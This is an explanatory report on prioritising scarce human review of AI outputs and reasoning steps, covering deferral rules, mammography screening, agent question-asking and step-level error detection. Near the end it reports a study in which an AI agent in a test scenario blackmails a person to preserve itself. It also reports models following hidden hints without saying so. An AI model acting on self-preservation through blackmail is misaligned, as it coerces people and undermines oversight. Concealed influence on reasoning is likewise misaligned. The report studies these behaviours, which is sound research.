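Suppose a service has 100 hard cases and 100 easier ones. On the hard cases, the AI is wrong 30% of the time and people are wrong 28% of the time. On the easier cases, the AI is wrong 15% of the time and people are wrong 2% of the time. People have time for only 100 of the 200 cases.

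| Cases sent to people | Errors in the hard cases | Errors in the easier cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| The 100 hard cases | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| The 100 easier cases | 30 | 2 | 32 |

Sending people the cases where the AI is weakest prevents 2 errors, while sending them the cases where they have the larger advantage over the AI prevents 13. Chow's rule would select the cases where the AI is weakest. Learning to defer would send both groups, because people are better than the AI at both, but it would not determine which group should go first when a service can review only 100 cases.

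If some errors do more harm than others, the service should multiply a − h by the harm an error would do. The hard cases would come first here only if an error in them did more than 6.5 times as much harm. The difference a − h also accounts for the catch rate and repairability, because it equals the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer minus the chance that they replace a right answer with a wrong one.

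The rule is the same as setting a minimum advantage and raising it when people are busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions that when staffing is tight, OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass cases to staff. The threshold depends on the size of a − h, not just on which of the two is larger, so calibrating both estimates well matters more as capacity shrinks.

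With several reviewers, giving each case to the person best at it may not work, because one person may be best at more cases than they can take. Suppose a senior reviewer would get case X wrong 2% of the time and case Y 3% of the time, while a junior reviewer would get them wrong 4% and 20% of the time. If each can take only one case, the senior should take Y and the junior X, for an expected total of 0.07 errors rather than 0.22 the other way round.

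Alves and colleagues built a system that solves this assignment problem for a batch of cases, such as one day's work, with a separate caseload limit for each person. One model estimates the AI's chance of being right, and another estimates each reviewer's. A solver then searches for the assignment with the lowest expected loss from errors. The second model needs only one reviewer's decision on each past case, which is useful because few organisations have every reviewer judge every case.

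The system was tested on bank-account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts, whose chance of error varied with the application's details. It cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. This result may not carry over to real teams, because the simulation assigned past cases to analysts at random. A real team might give its best people the hardest cases, which would make analysts' records harder to compare. The test also gave the classifier only about a tenth of the cases, although software could handle far more.

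Later work drops the assumption that reviewers are equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) predicts a person's accuracy partly from how many cases they have already handled, so it can account for how sending them one case makes them less accurate on later ones. It also sets lower and upper limits on each person's workload.

Organisations can also save human time by having an AI rater screen outputs first and return the ones it rejects to the AI for another attempt. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, model this as a set of queues and find that the best amount of screening depends on whether reviewers' time or the AI's capacity is in short supply. Suppose 80 of every 100 outputs are right, and the rater rejects 10% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. People would then receive 72 right outputs and 6 wrong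 ones. If they have time for only 50 reviews, screening raises the number of right outputs they can approve from 40 to about 46. If they have time to read everything and the AI's capacity is the limit, screening lowers the number approved per 100 outputs from 80 to 72. The AI also uses capacity redoing the 8 right outputs that the rater rejected.

Lin and Zhang also find that which tasks should get priority for screening can depend on whether people or AI capacity is scarce. When people are scarce, priority should go to tasks where the rater is strict, because the outputs that pass are more likely to be good. When AI capacity is scarce, priority should go to tasks where the rater is lenient, because they create less rework.

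### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence that a risk score can direct human attention well comes from a Swedish trial of mammography. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to Springer Medicine. The software also highlighted suspicious areas.

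An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found that AI support cut the number of readings by 44.3%. The reduction was almost the same in the whole trial, with 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, or about 1.15 and 2.07 per woman (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*).

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers the following two years. Screening had found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

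Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to test whether AI support increased these cancers by more than 20%, and it found no such increase.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the trial's raw counts. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Over the next two years, another 82 appeared in the AI group and 93 in the control group. So AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the other 65 may have been slow-growing cancers that would have appeared after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm.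 Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial combined directing second readings with highlighting suspicious areas, so it cannot separate their benefits. It also used only one AI system and one type of mammography device, with fairly experienced radiologists. At least one radiologist read each examination, so the trial did not test what happens when low-scoring cases go unread.

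A risk score can add human work rather than reduce it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read every examination as usual. Any examination with a high enough AI score also went to a joint discussion, even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

The Swedish trial is much weaker evidence about open-ended AI work. The software assessed images that it had not produced, so it was not checking its own work. Radiologists were answering one fixed question, and two years of follow-up revealed many of the cancers they had missed. An AI-written report can be wrong in many ways, and there may be no later event that reveals the error. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI support for open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model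 alone scored 92%. That trial tested AI advice, not the ordering of reviews, but it is a reason not to assume that success in screening will carry over to open-ended work.

### Supervising a fleet of robots

People can review finished outputs in any order, but running agents keep changing while they wait for review, and an agent that gets stuck does nothing until someone helps it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore describes overseeing many continuously running agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, and treats rules for when to ask a person as central to it.

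Robotics researchers had already studied a version of this problem. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, consider N robots that share one control policy and a much smaller number M of human supervisors. Each supervisor can help one robot at a time, either by operating it remotely or by resetting it after a failure. Remote operation also produces training data, which improves the policy for the whole fleet. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

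return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In the experiments, the reward was the number of completed tasks, and human time was measured in hundreds of time steps. Suppose 10 people supervise 100 robots. If the fleet completes 2,000 tasks with 49 units of human time, the return is (10/100) × 2,000 / (1 + 49), or 4. If it completes 2,400 tasks with 79 units, the return falls to 3, even though the fleet did more work.

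At each step, Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor must stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free, so the method can also learn to stop using people's time. The version that Hoque and colleagues propose helps robots that are already stuck first, then those whose policy is most uncertain, then those most likely to get stuck. At first, it leaves stuck robots idle so that people can spend their time on demonstrations that improve a weak policy.

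Hoque and colleagues compared this version with random allocation, with a fleet that received only resets, and with adaptations of two methods designed for single robots. In simulations of 100 robots and 10 supervisors, with software acting as the supervisors, it had the highest return on all three tasks, by a factor of up to 8.8. The advantage was small in a test with four real robot arms and two people. One likely reason is that several ways of pushing a block can be equally good, and people choose among them arbitrarily. This makes the robot's policy uncertain about which push to make, even though it does not need help.

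The measure is also limited for safety because it counts failures only through the tasks they prevent. In the simulation of a robot hand turning a cube, the proposed method had the highest return but needed more resets than the alternatives. More resets may be acceptable when a failure means a dropped cube, but the measure needs a separate penalty for harm when an agent can delete a company's files.

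### When software agents should ask for help

A software agent that lacks information can ask its user, search for the answer itself, or carry on with other parts of the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other whether customers can combine two discounts.

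In their model, each agent needs one missing fact. With probability p the fact is in the available records, and if it is, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, this chance starts at 30% and falls to about 4% after four failures. An agent with nothing else to do can ask its question and keep searching while the person is busy. Another search is worthwhile as long as

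q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the probability that the person is available in a given period, and c is the cost of a search. The left side is the chance of success multiplied by the answering time and delay that it would save. With η and w at 1, a at 0.5 and c at 0.1, the agent should stop after five failed searches.

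When the agent should first ask depends on the penalty for interrupting a person. In the same example, it should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if the penalty is 8.

An agent that has other work to do may need to ask a person sooner, because it can work while it waits for the answer, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In one example, giving the agent one extra unit of work changes its best first step from searching to asking, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves can have a similar effect. In another example, allowing withdrawal lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance of a human answer from 50% to 75%. An organisation that judges agents by how rarely they ask could therefore end up with a worse system.

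The value of a question also depends on whether the user can answer it, much as the value of a review depends on whether the errors it finds can be fixed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 software engineering tasks with incomplete instructions to estimate how much each type of missing information affects an agent's success, and separately examines which questions users can answer.

When several agents share one person, the right order can depend on everything in the queue. Wang and colleagues give an example with three tasks. Task A is urgent, but there is a 75% chance that its agent can find the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer it. These are the expected total costs, depending on which question the person answers first:

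| Tasks waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

If only questions A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. If C is also waiting, it is better to answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave the person free for C. So no score calculated from each question alone can always give the best order. In this example, though, answering A first when C is waiting is only about 4% worse than the best choice, so a simple score may still be good enough in practice.

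Calculating the best order exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, and combine the results:

estimated cost = sum of V(i) + sum over pairs of [V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j)]

V(i) is the cost of task i when it has its own person, and V(i, j) is the cost of tasks i and j when they share one. The term in brackets is the extra cost of sharing. If both agents can do nothing but wait for answers, this extra cost is the delay cost of the less urgent task multiplied by the average wait. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, the average wait is 2 periods and the extra cost is 1 × 2 = 2.

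In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method's cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than under three standard rules for when to ask. In a smaller test, AI agents completed every purchasing task correctly, and the method had the lowest average cost in every setting.

The model assumes the system knows the chances of finding each answer, people always answer correctly, and agents recognise when they lack information. The last assumption leaves out the confident errors that the signals for finished outputs also miss. A coding agent that assumes the wrong time zone without noticing the ambiguity will never ask, so its task will not appear in the queue.

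## Choosing which reasoning steps to inspect

A reviewer checking a wrong answer still has to find the error, and the model's written reasoning may be long. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) examined 20 solutions that an open model with 14 billion parameters wrote for difficult mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. At that length, 100 solutions would contain about 14,400 sentences, so a service checking them needs a rule for choosing which steps to inspect as well as which answers.

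### The first wrong step

Reviewers usually look for the first invalid step in a chain of reasoning. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle about football players who swap positions. The model wrote that Alice was now right midfielder and that she and Claire then traded places, but it concluded that Claire was now left midfielder instead of right midfielder. Its final answer, that Claire ended the match as left midfielder, followed correctly from this mistake, so a reviewer who compared the last step only with the line before it would have found no fault.

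*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for correcting the first error. A failed reasoning chain would have had to get past that error to succeed, and later errors are often consequences of it that may disappear once it is fixed. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that correctness is hard to define for steps after the first error. For instance, a later step might do perfect arithmetic on a wrong number.

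Reviewers could read from the beginning until they reach the first wrong step, but this would take a lot of time for long chains, even when the error is relatively early. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found some support for this approach in a small model's attempts at competition problems. More than 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid were in the first 30% of the chain, and 43.5% of the failed chains had only one invalid segment. But Yang and colleagues found that more than 60% of first errors in their failed chains came after the 50th step. Both findings can hold for long chains, since the first 30% of a 400-step chain is 120 steps.

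### Risk and influence

How likely a step is to be wrong is different from how much the answer depends on it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) collected 2,017 solutions that contained a wrong step. Of these, 231 (11%) reached the right answer anyway, so correcting the step would not have changed the result.

The value of checking a step depends on both properties:

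value of checking a step = risk × catch rate × (chance of a right answer if the step is corrected − chance if it is left alone)

Suppose step A has a 30% risk of being wrong, and correcting an error there would raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 70%. Step B has only a 10% risk, but correcting an error there would raise the chance from 10% to 90%. If the reviewer catches every error, checking A raises the chance of a right answer by 3 percentage points on average, and checking B raises it by 8. The reviewer should check B first, although A is three times as likely to be wrong.

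### Measuring influence by resampling

Researchers measure how much an answer depends on a step by having the model continue from that point many times and comparing the final answers. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this for individual tokens in GPT-3.5's answers in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). At each position in a finished answer, they substituted other tokens the model could plausibly have chosen and sampled new continuations from each.

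A forking token is one that would lead to a very different outcome if it were exchanged for another. For example, if a model is working out who the British head of state is, writing that the current year is 2021 leads to Queen Elizabeth, and writing 2024 leads to King Charles. In one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the outcomes suddenly shifted to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks, which a reviewer would be unlikely to check.

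Bogdan and colleagues applied the same idea to whole sentences. For each sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from 100 continuations in which the model wrote something else in its place. They counted only replacements with a different meaning, because a paraphrase would reveal little about the original sentence. Their measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart:

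importance = sum over answers of P(without) × ln[P(without) / P(with)]

P(with) is the share of continuations that reach a given answer when the sentence stays, and P(without) is the share when the model replaces the sentence. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If the correct answer appears 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, the importance is 0.38. If the share without it were 78% instead, the importance would be 0.001.

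A sentence can score high whether it helped or hurt. A sentence that lowered the share of right answers from 80% to 40% would score 0.33, almost as much as one that raised it from 40% to 80%. A reviewer who does not know the right answer can use the score to find the sentences that most affected the outcome, but still has to judge whether they led the model toward the right answer.

In one of the solutions, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits of four bits each make 20 bits. This is wrong, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The expected accuracy of the continuations fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and expected accuracy rose sharply. The model then calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal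 and has 19 binary digits, and later worked out why its first idea had failed.

Earlier researchers measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and making it answer immediately. That method misses the importance of sentence 13, because a model interrupted there has not yet done the conversion that the sentence led to. It also gives the most weight to calculations, even when an earlier plan determined them. With resampling, the most important sentences tended to be those that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work.

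Resampling takes too much computation for everyday review. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average solution in the study would need about 14,400 continuations. A reviewer could instead read only the sentences that make plans or express doubt, which were about 30% of the total. This would direct attention to influential sentences but skip most calculations, and an arithmetic error can also make the answer wrong. Bogdan and colleagues also tested a signal that needs less computation, based on which earlier sentences the model's attention mechanism concentrates on. Its average correlation with a sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, was only 0.22.

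### Finding wrong steps by adding noise

Wen and colleagues estimate which steps are likely to be wrong without generating any new text. The probability that the model gave each token is an imperfect guide because, as with whole answers, it can be low just when there were several good ways to continue. In the football puzzle, the model began its last sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.252. "After" and "Now" were nearly as likely and led to the same final answer. The word that caused the error, "left", had a probability of 0.773, so a rule that flagged improbable tokens would have picked "At" first.

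The method instead tests how easily a token's probability changes. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The method adds small random noise to the embeddings of the question and the response, then recalculates the probability of every token already in the response. In the example, noise barely changed the probability of "At", from 0.252 to 0.248. The probability of "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696, and the probability of the correct word, "right", rose from 0.222 to 0.295.

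They repeat this 20 times and score each token by how much its log-probability varies:

score = variance of ln P(token | noisy preceding tokens)

A step's score is the highest score of any token in it. In a second version, called adversarial noise, the researchers calculate which small change to the embeddings would make the whole response less likely. They apply it once and score each token by how far its log-probability falls. This added only 0.28 seconds to the average response, which took 12.79 seconds to generate.

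The main test used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 300 faulty responses from each of two datasets, one of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. GPT-5.6 labelled the first wrong step in each response. People checked 180 of the labels and agreed with 93.9%. Each method then flagged the 10% or 20% of steps with the highest scores. These are the shares of responses in which the flagged steps included the first wrong one, across the six combinations of model and dataset:

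| Signal | 10% of steps flagged | 20% of steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 15–27% | 28–50% |
| Token entropy | 13–25% | 24–50% |
| Random noise | 28–40% | 46–55% |
| Adversarial noise | 34–45% | 50–59% |

Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Flagging 10% or 20% of steps at random would catch the first wrong step about 10% or 20% of the time, so all four signals carry some information. Adversarial noise performed best in every combination, but a reviewer who read only the 10% of steps it ranked highest would miss the first wrong step in more than half of the faulty responses. Averaged over the six combinations, the top 10% contained 38.5% of first wrong steps, and the next 10% added only about 16 percentage points.

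The researchers also tested two larger models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-27B, on harder, graduate-level science questions. Adversarial noise placed 32% and 36% of first wrong steps in the top 10%, compared with 21% and 23% for token probability. Comparing several sampled answers worked better than adversarial noise for detecting false facts in biographies. A model that has learned a false fact may keep repeating it under noise.

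These scores rank steps within one response and are not probabilities, so a service can't merge the steps of 100 responses into a single queue. It first has to choose the suspicious responses with the output-level signals described earlier. The service also needs access to the model's embeddings and, for adversarial noise, to its gradients, which rules out most commercial models.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the flags lead to better answers, using GPT-5.6 in place of a human inspector. If a flagged step introduced an error, the inspector explained it and suggested a revision. The original model then tried again with this feedback. On 100 precalculus problems, Llama-3.1-8B got 43% right by majority vote over several attempts. Inspecting the 10% of steps flagged by adversarial noise raised this to 51%, while inspecting the same number flagged by token probability left it at 43%.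 When the inspector checked 20% of steps, both signals gave 54%, so a good ranking mattered more when fewer steps were checked.

### Stated confidence and the cost of false alarms

A simpler approach is to have the model state its confidence after each step. Theron tested this on mathematics problems with four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4. After each step, the models gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong steps. Theron checked 30 solutions without seeing Claude's labels, and their labels matched in 28.

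The models' stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors. Their average confidence at the first wrong step in the 2,017 faulty solutions was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of errors in Llama's solutions and at no more than 1.6% of errors in the other models' solutions. When Theron compared sound and faulty steps at the same position in a chain, confidence distinguished them with an area under the curve of between 0.500 and 0.561, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

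The models also failed to account for how uncertainty accumulates across steps. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is only 77%. The models reported nearly the same confidence in the whole chain as in the latest step.

The models did not notice their errors, but they responded when someone else expressed doubt. Theron cut solutions off at the first wrong step, set both confidence figures to either 10% or 95%, and had the model continue. With the ordinary prompt, the share of solutions that recovered was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher at 10% than at 95%. But when Theron put the low figure after sound steps, models abandoned good work and success fell by up to 22.8 points. The largest loss came with a different prompt, which told the model to re-examine its work whenever its stated confidence in the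 chain was below 50%.

Whether it helps to act on a flag therefore depends on the precision of the flagging rule, which is the share of flagged steps that are really wrong. Let π be the precision, G the gain from doubting a wrong step, and L the loss from doubting a sound one. The average effect of a flag is πG − (1 − π)L, which is positive only when

π > L / (G + L)

For Llama with the re-examination prompt, G was 15.9 points and L was 22.8, so at least 58.9% of flags have to be right. These are the results for all four models:

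| Model | Gain and loss, ordinary prompt | Break-even precision | Gain and loss, re-examination prompt | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 and 3.5 | 35.8% | 15.0 and 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 and 13.0 | 56.0% | 15.9 and 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 and 7.6 | 67.3% | 2.5 and 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 and 18.1 | 44.6% | 35.0 and 9.1 | 20.5% |

The figures for Phi-4 are the least certain, because they come from only 25 faulty and 18 sound partial solutions.

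Automatic flags could easily fall short of these thresholds. Suppose a 20-step chain has one wrong step, and a rule flags two steps and includes the wrong one 45% of the time, the best result for adversarial noise in the table above. Only 22.5% of its flags are right, which is below the break-even precision in seven of the eight cases. Now suppose a person checks each flag before the model sees it, catching 80% of wrong steps and mistakenly rejecting 5% of sound ones. About 82% of the confirmed flags will be right, which is above the break-even precision in all eight cases, but only 36% of wrong steps will be flagged and confirmed. Precision would be lower in real queues because they also contain sound chains, in which every flag is a false alarm.

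False alarms also accumulate when a rule checks every step as the model writes. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, a model whose first five steps are all correct has a 23% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in those steps.

The four models were small by current standards, and none was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through long chains before answering. Reasoning models can be much better at finding errors in a finished chain. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that OpenAI's o3 located the first error in 91% of faulty arithmetic chains, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4. Theron did not test whether the four models would do better if they reviewed their work in a separate pass. Until someone shows that stated confidence works in larger models, a separate check of the finished chain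 looks like a safer way to flag steps for review.

### Choosing solutions to label for a process reward model

Process reward models can also find wrong steps, since they score each step of a chain directly. They need many labelled steps for training, so developers must already allocate scarce review before training, when they choose which solutions to label.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues relied on people to label the convincing wrong solutions described earlier. Other researchers trained process reward models on these labels, and the models scored up to 57.5% on ProcessBench, a later benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that no step is wrong.

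Duan and colleagues use a different selection rule in their method, ActPRM, which got its labels from a model, QwQ-32B. ActPRM trains an ensemble of small classifiers that share one language model, and each classifier estimates the probability that a step is correct. The method sends a solution for labelling if the ensemble is unsure about any step up to and including the first one it predicts to be wrong. The ensemble counts as unsure if its average confidence in its verdict is below 95% or if the classifiers' estimates have a standard deviation above 0.005. QwQ-32B then reads the whole solution, so ActPRM saves labels by skipping solutions rather than steps within them.

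In a test with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM matched the accuracy of training on all of them while using half the labels. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3 points lower. Duan and colleagues then applied ActPRM to about 1.06 million unlabelled solutions and used QwQ-32B to label the 563,030 that ActPRM kept. The resulting model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench. The researchers estimate that it used 20% as much labelling as the best earlier model of its size, which scored 74.3%, and 6% as much as another model, which scored 73.5%.

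The two selection rules find different errors. Lightman and colleagues looked for solutions the process reward model was confidently wrong about, which requires knowing the final answers. ActPRM needs no answer key, but it skips any error the whole ensemble is confident about.

ActPRM's savings may also be smaller with human labellers. Duan and colleagues measured labelling cost by the amount of text the labelling model generated. A person might need much longer for a solution on which the ensemble is uncertain than for an average one, but the study did not test this. QwQ-32B scored 81.6% on ProcessBench, so its labels also contain errors. People could be more useful here checking a sample of the machine's labels, as they did for Wen and colleagues, than labelling everything themselves.

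### Does correcting a step correct the answer?

Finding the first wrong step is useful only if the model can reach the right answer once someone corrects that step. Yang and colleagues tested this on 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. They gave the model one of its failed reasoning chains and a reference solution, and had it identify the first wrong step and write a single replacement. The model then continued from the replacement 32 times without seeing the reference solution.

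| Where the model continued from | Right answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The original wrong step | 0.0713% | 29 of 334 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.0726% | 31 of 334 |
| A correction written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 of 334 |
| A correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 of 334 |

A well-informed correction made success about 22 times as likely, but more than 98% of the continuations still failed. With one continuation per correction, reviewers would need to make about 67 corrections, on average, to gain one extra right answer. Sampling many continuations from each correction uses human time better, provided that software can recognise a right answer. With 32 continuations each, the corrections led to at least one right answer on 24% of the problems, compared with 9% for the original wrong steps.

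The table also shows that deleting the wrong step and letting the model try again barely helped, and that a correction written without the reference solution helped only a little. A reviewer who can see that a step is wrong but does not know what should replace it would therefore achieve little on problems this hard. The same limit on repairability applies to finished answers. Retrying can work better on other problems. Zhu and colleagues continued failed chains several times from the last valid step, and more than 20% of the chains reached the right answer at least once.

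Models sometimes recover from bad reasoning steps without help. Von Recum and colleagues took correct chains from nine reasoning models, altered them at different points, and had each model continue from its own altered chain. The changes included wrong steps, invented facts and unrelated text. Most of the models still got most of the problems right, often after writing something like "wait" and returning to the problem. Two of the largest kept more than 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row. But a wrong step lengthened the reasoning of eight models by 9% to 32%, and the ninth wrote nearly five times as much.

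Paraphrasing the reasoning while keeping its meaning reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and checked themselves less. Reviewers who tidy the wording of a chain while correcting it could reduce accuracy in a similar way.

These results probably overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, and inserted errors the models had not made themselves. A model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it again on each retry. In Theron's study, only 11% of solutions with a natural error reached the right answer, although those models were also weaker.

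Corrections can also fail to change what the model does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a test scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail someone by threatening to reveal an affair. The researchers inserted sentences into the agent's reasoning that might deter it from blackmail, such as doubts or ethical objections. Sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning chains had almost no effect on how often the agent blackmailed. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose those that expressed the same ideas. These had much larger effects, and for some ideas they eliminated the blackmail.

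A reviewer may therefore do better to pick a good step from several that the model proposes than to write one. This may matter less in mathematics, where a correction supplies missing content. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, corrections by a larger model raised the success rate to 2.87%, compared with 1.56% when the original model made its own corrections.

Even a sentence that states the reason for a decision may have little effect on it. In the blackmail scenario, the models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reviewer would naturally want to correct. Because a model may repeat a deleted idea later, Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain, and counted the attempts this took. Statements about survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them changed the outcome by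 only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the Kullback–Leibler scale. In the two-answer example above, 0.001 was the difference between 78% and 80%. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

In some reasoning chains, bias is spread across many steps, so correcting one sentence would leave most of it in place. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was B. They selected 40 chains in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied increasingly long portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the copied portion grew, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had slightly biased many small choices, such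 as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, and the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

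## Choosing which internal variables to correct

Correcting a model's written reasoning may have no effect on its answer. A concept bottleneck model, however, computes its answer only from its concepts, so a corrected concept value always enters the calculation. Software can therefore calculate how much each possible correction would change the answer before a person reviews anything.

### What happens when a person overwrites a concept

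The model has two parts. The first estimates the probability that each concept is present, and the second turns those estimates into a probability for each possible answer. Suppose the first part gives a 0.9 probability that the bird in a photograph has a striped chest, but a person can see that the chest is plain. The person replaces 0.9 with 0, and only the second part runs again. The correction doesn't change either part, so the model may make the same mistake on the next photograph.

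Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying true values from their datasets' labels. On knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

The benefit of correction depends on how the second part learned to use the concepts. In an independent model, it learns from the true concept values. In a joint model, both parts train together, and the second part learns from the first part's predictions. Without corrections, the independent X-ray model was slightly less accurate than the joint one. It was more accurate once all ten concepts were set to their true values, which its second part had trained on. In a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight during training, setting them to their true values slightly increased the error.

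### Six ways to order the corrections

Koh and colleagues corrected the X-ray concepts in a fixed order and the bird concepts in a random one. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared random order with five ways of scoring concepts, where the highest-scoring concept is corrected first.

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a model predicts two concepts, A at 0.5 and B at 0.9, and gives the answer "yes" a probability of σ(0.2A + 4B − 2), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The probability of "yes" is then 0.85.

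In the formulas below, p is the predicted probability that a concept is present, and y is the model's current answer probabilities. If a person sets the concept to absent, y becomes y0, and if they set it to present, y becomes y1. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of change that Bogdan and colleagues used for sentences.

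| Rule | Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random number | – | – |
| Concept uncertainty | H(p) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Contribution to the answer | Sum over answers of the size of (p × slope of the answer's probability in p) | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Expected change in the answer | (1 − p) × KL(y0, y) + p × KL(y1, y) | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| Expected fall in uncertainty | H(y) − [(1 − p) × H(y0) + p × H(y1)] | 0.00 | 0.08 |
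| True error | Size of (p − true value) | 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.9 |

Concept uncertainty, which applies uncertainty sampling to corrections, picks A because its probability is 0.5, the most uncertain value possible. But A hardly affects the probability of "yes", which would be 0.83 if A were absent and 0.86 if it were present. If B were absent, the probability of "yes" would fall to 0.13. Expected change therefore picks B, even though the model predicts B with fairly high confidence. If the system answers "yes" whenever the probability is above 0.5, correcting A can't change the answer, so the correction has no value of information.

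The formula for expected fall in uncertainty has the opposite sign in Shin and colleagues' paper, which would put the least useful concepts first. The table's version matches their description of the rule.

The true-error rule can't be used in practice because it requires the true values that reviewers are asked to supply. It isn't ideal either, because it ignores how much a concept matters, so if B is present, as the model expects, the rule would start with A.

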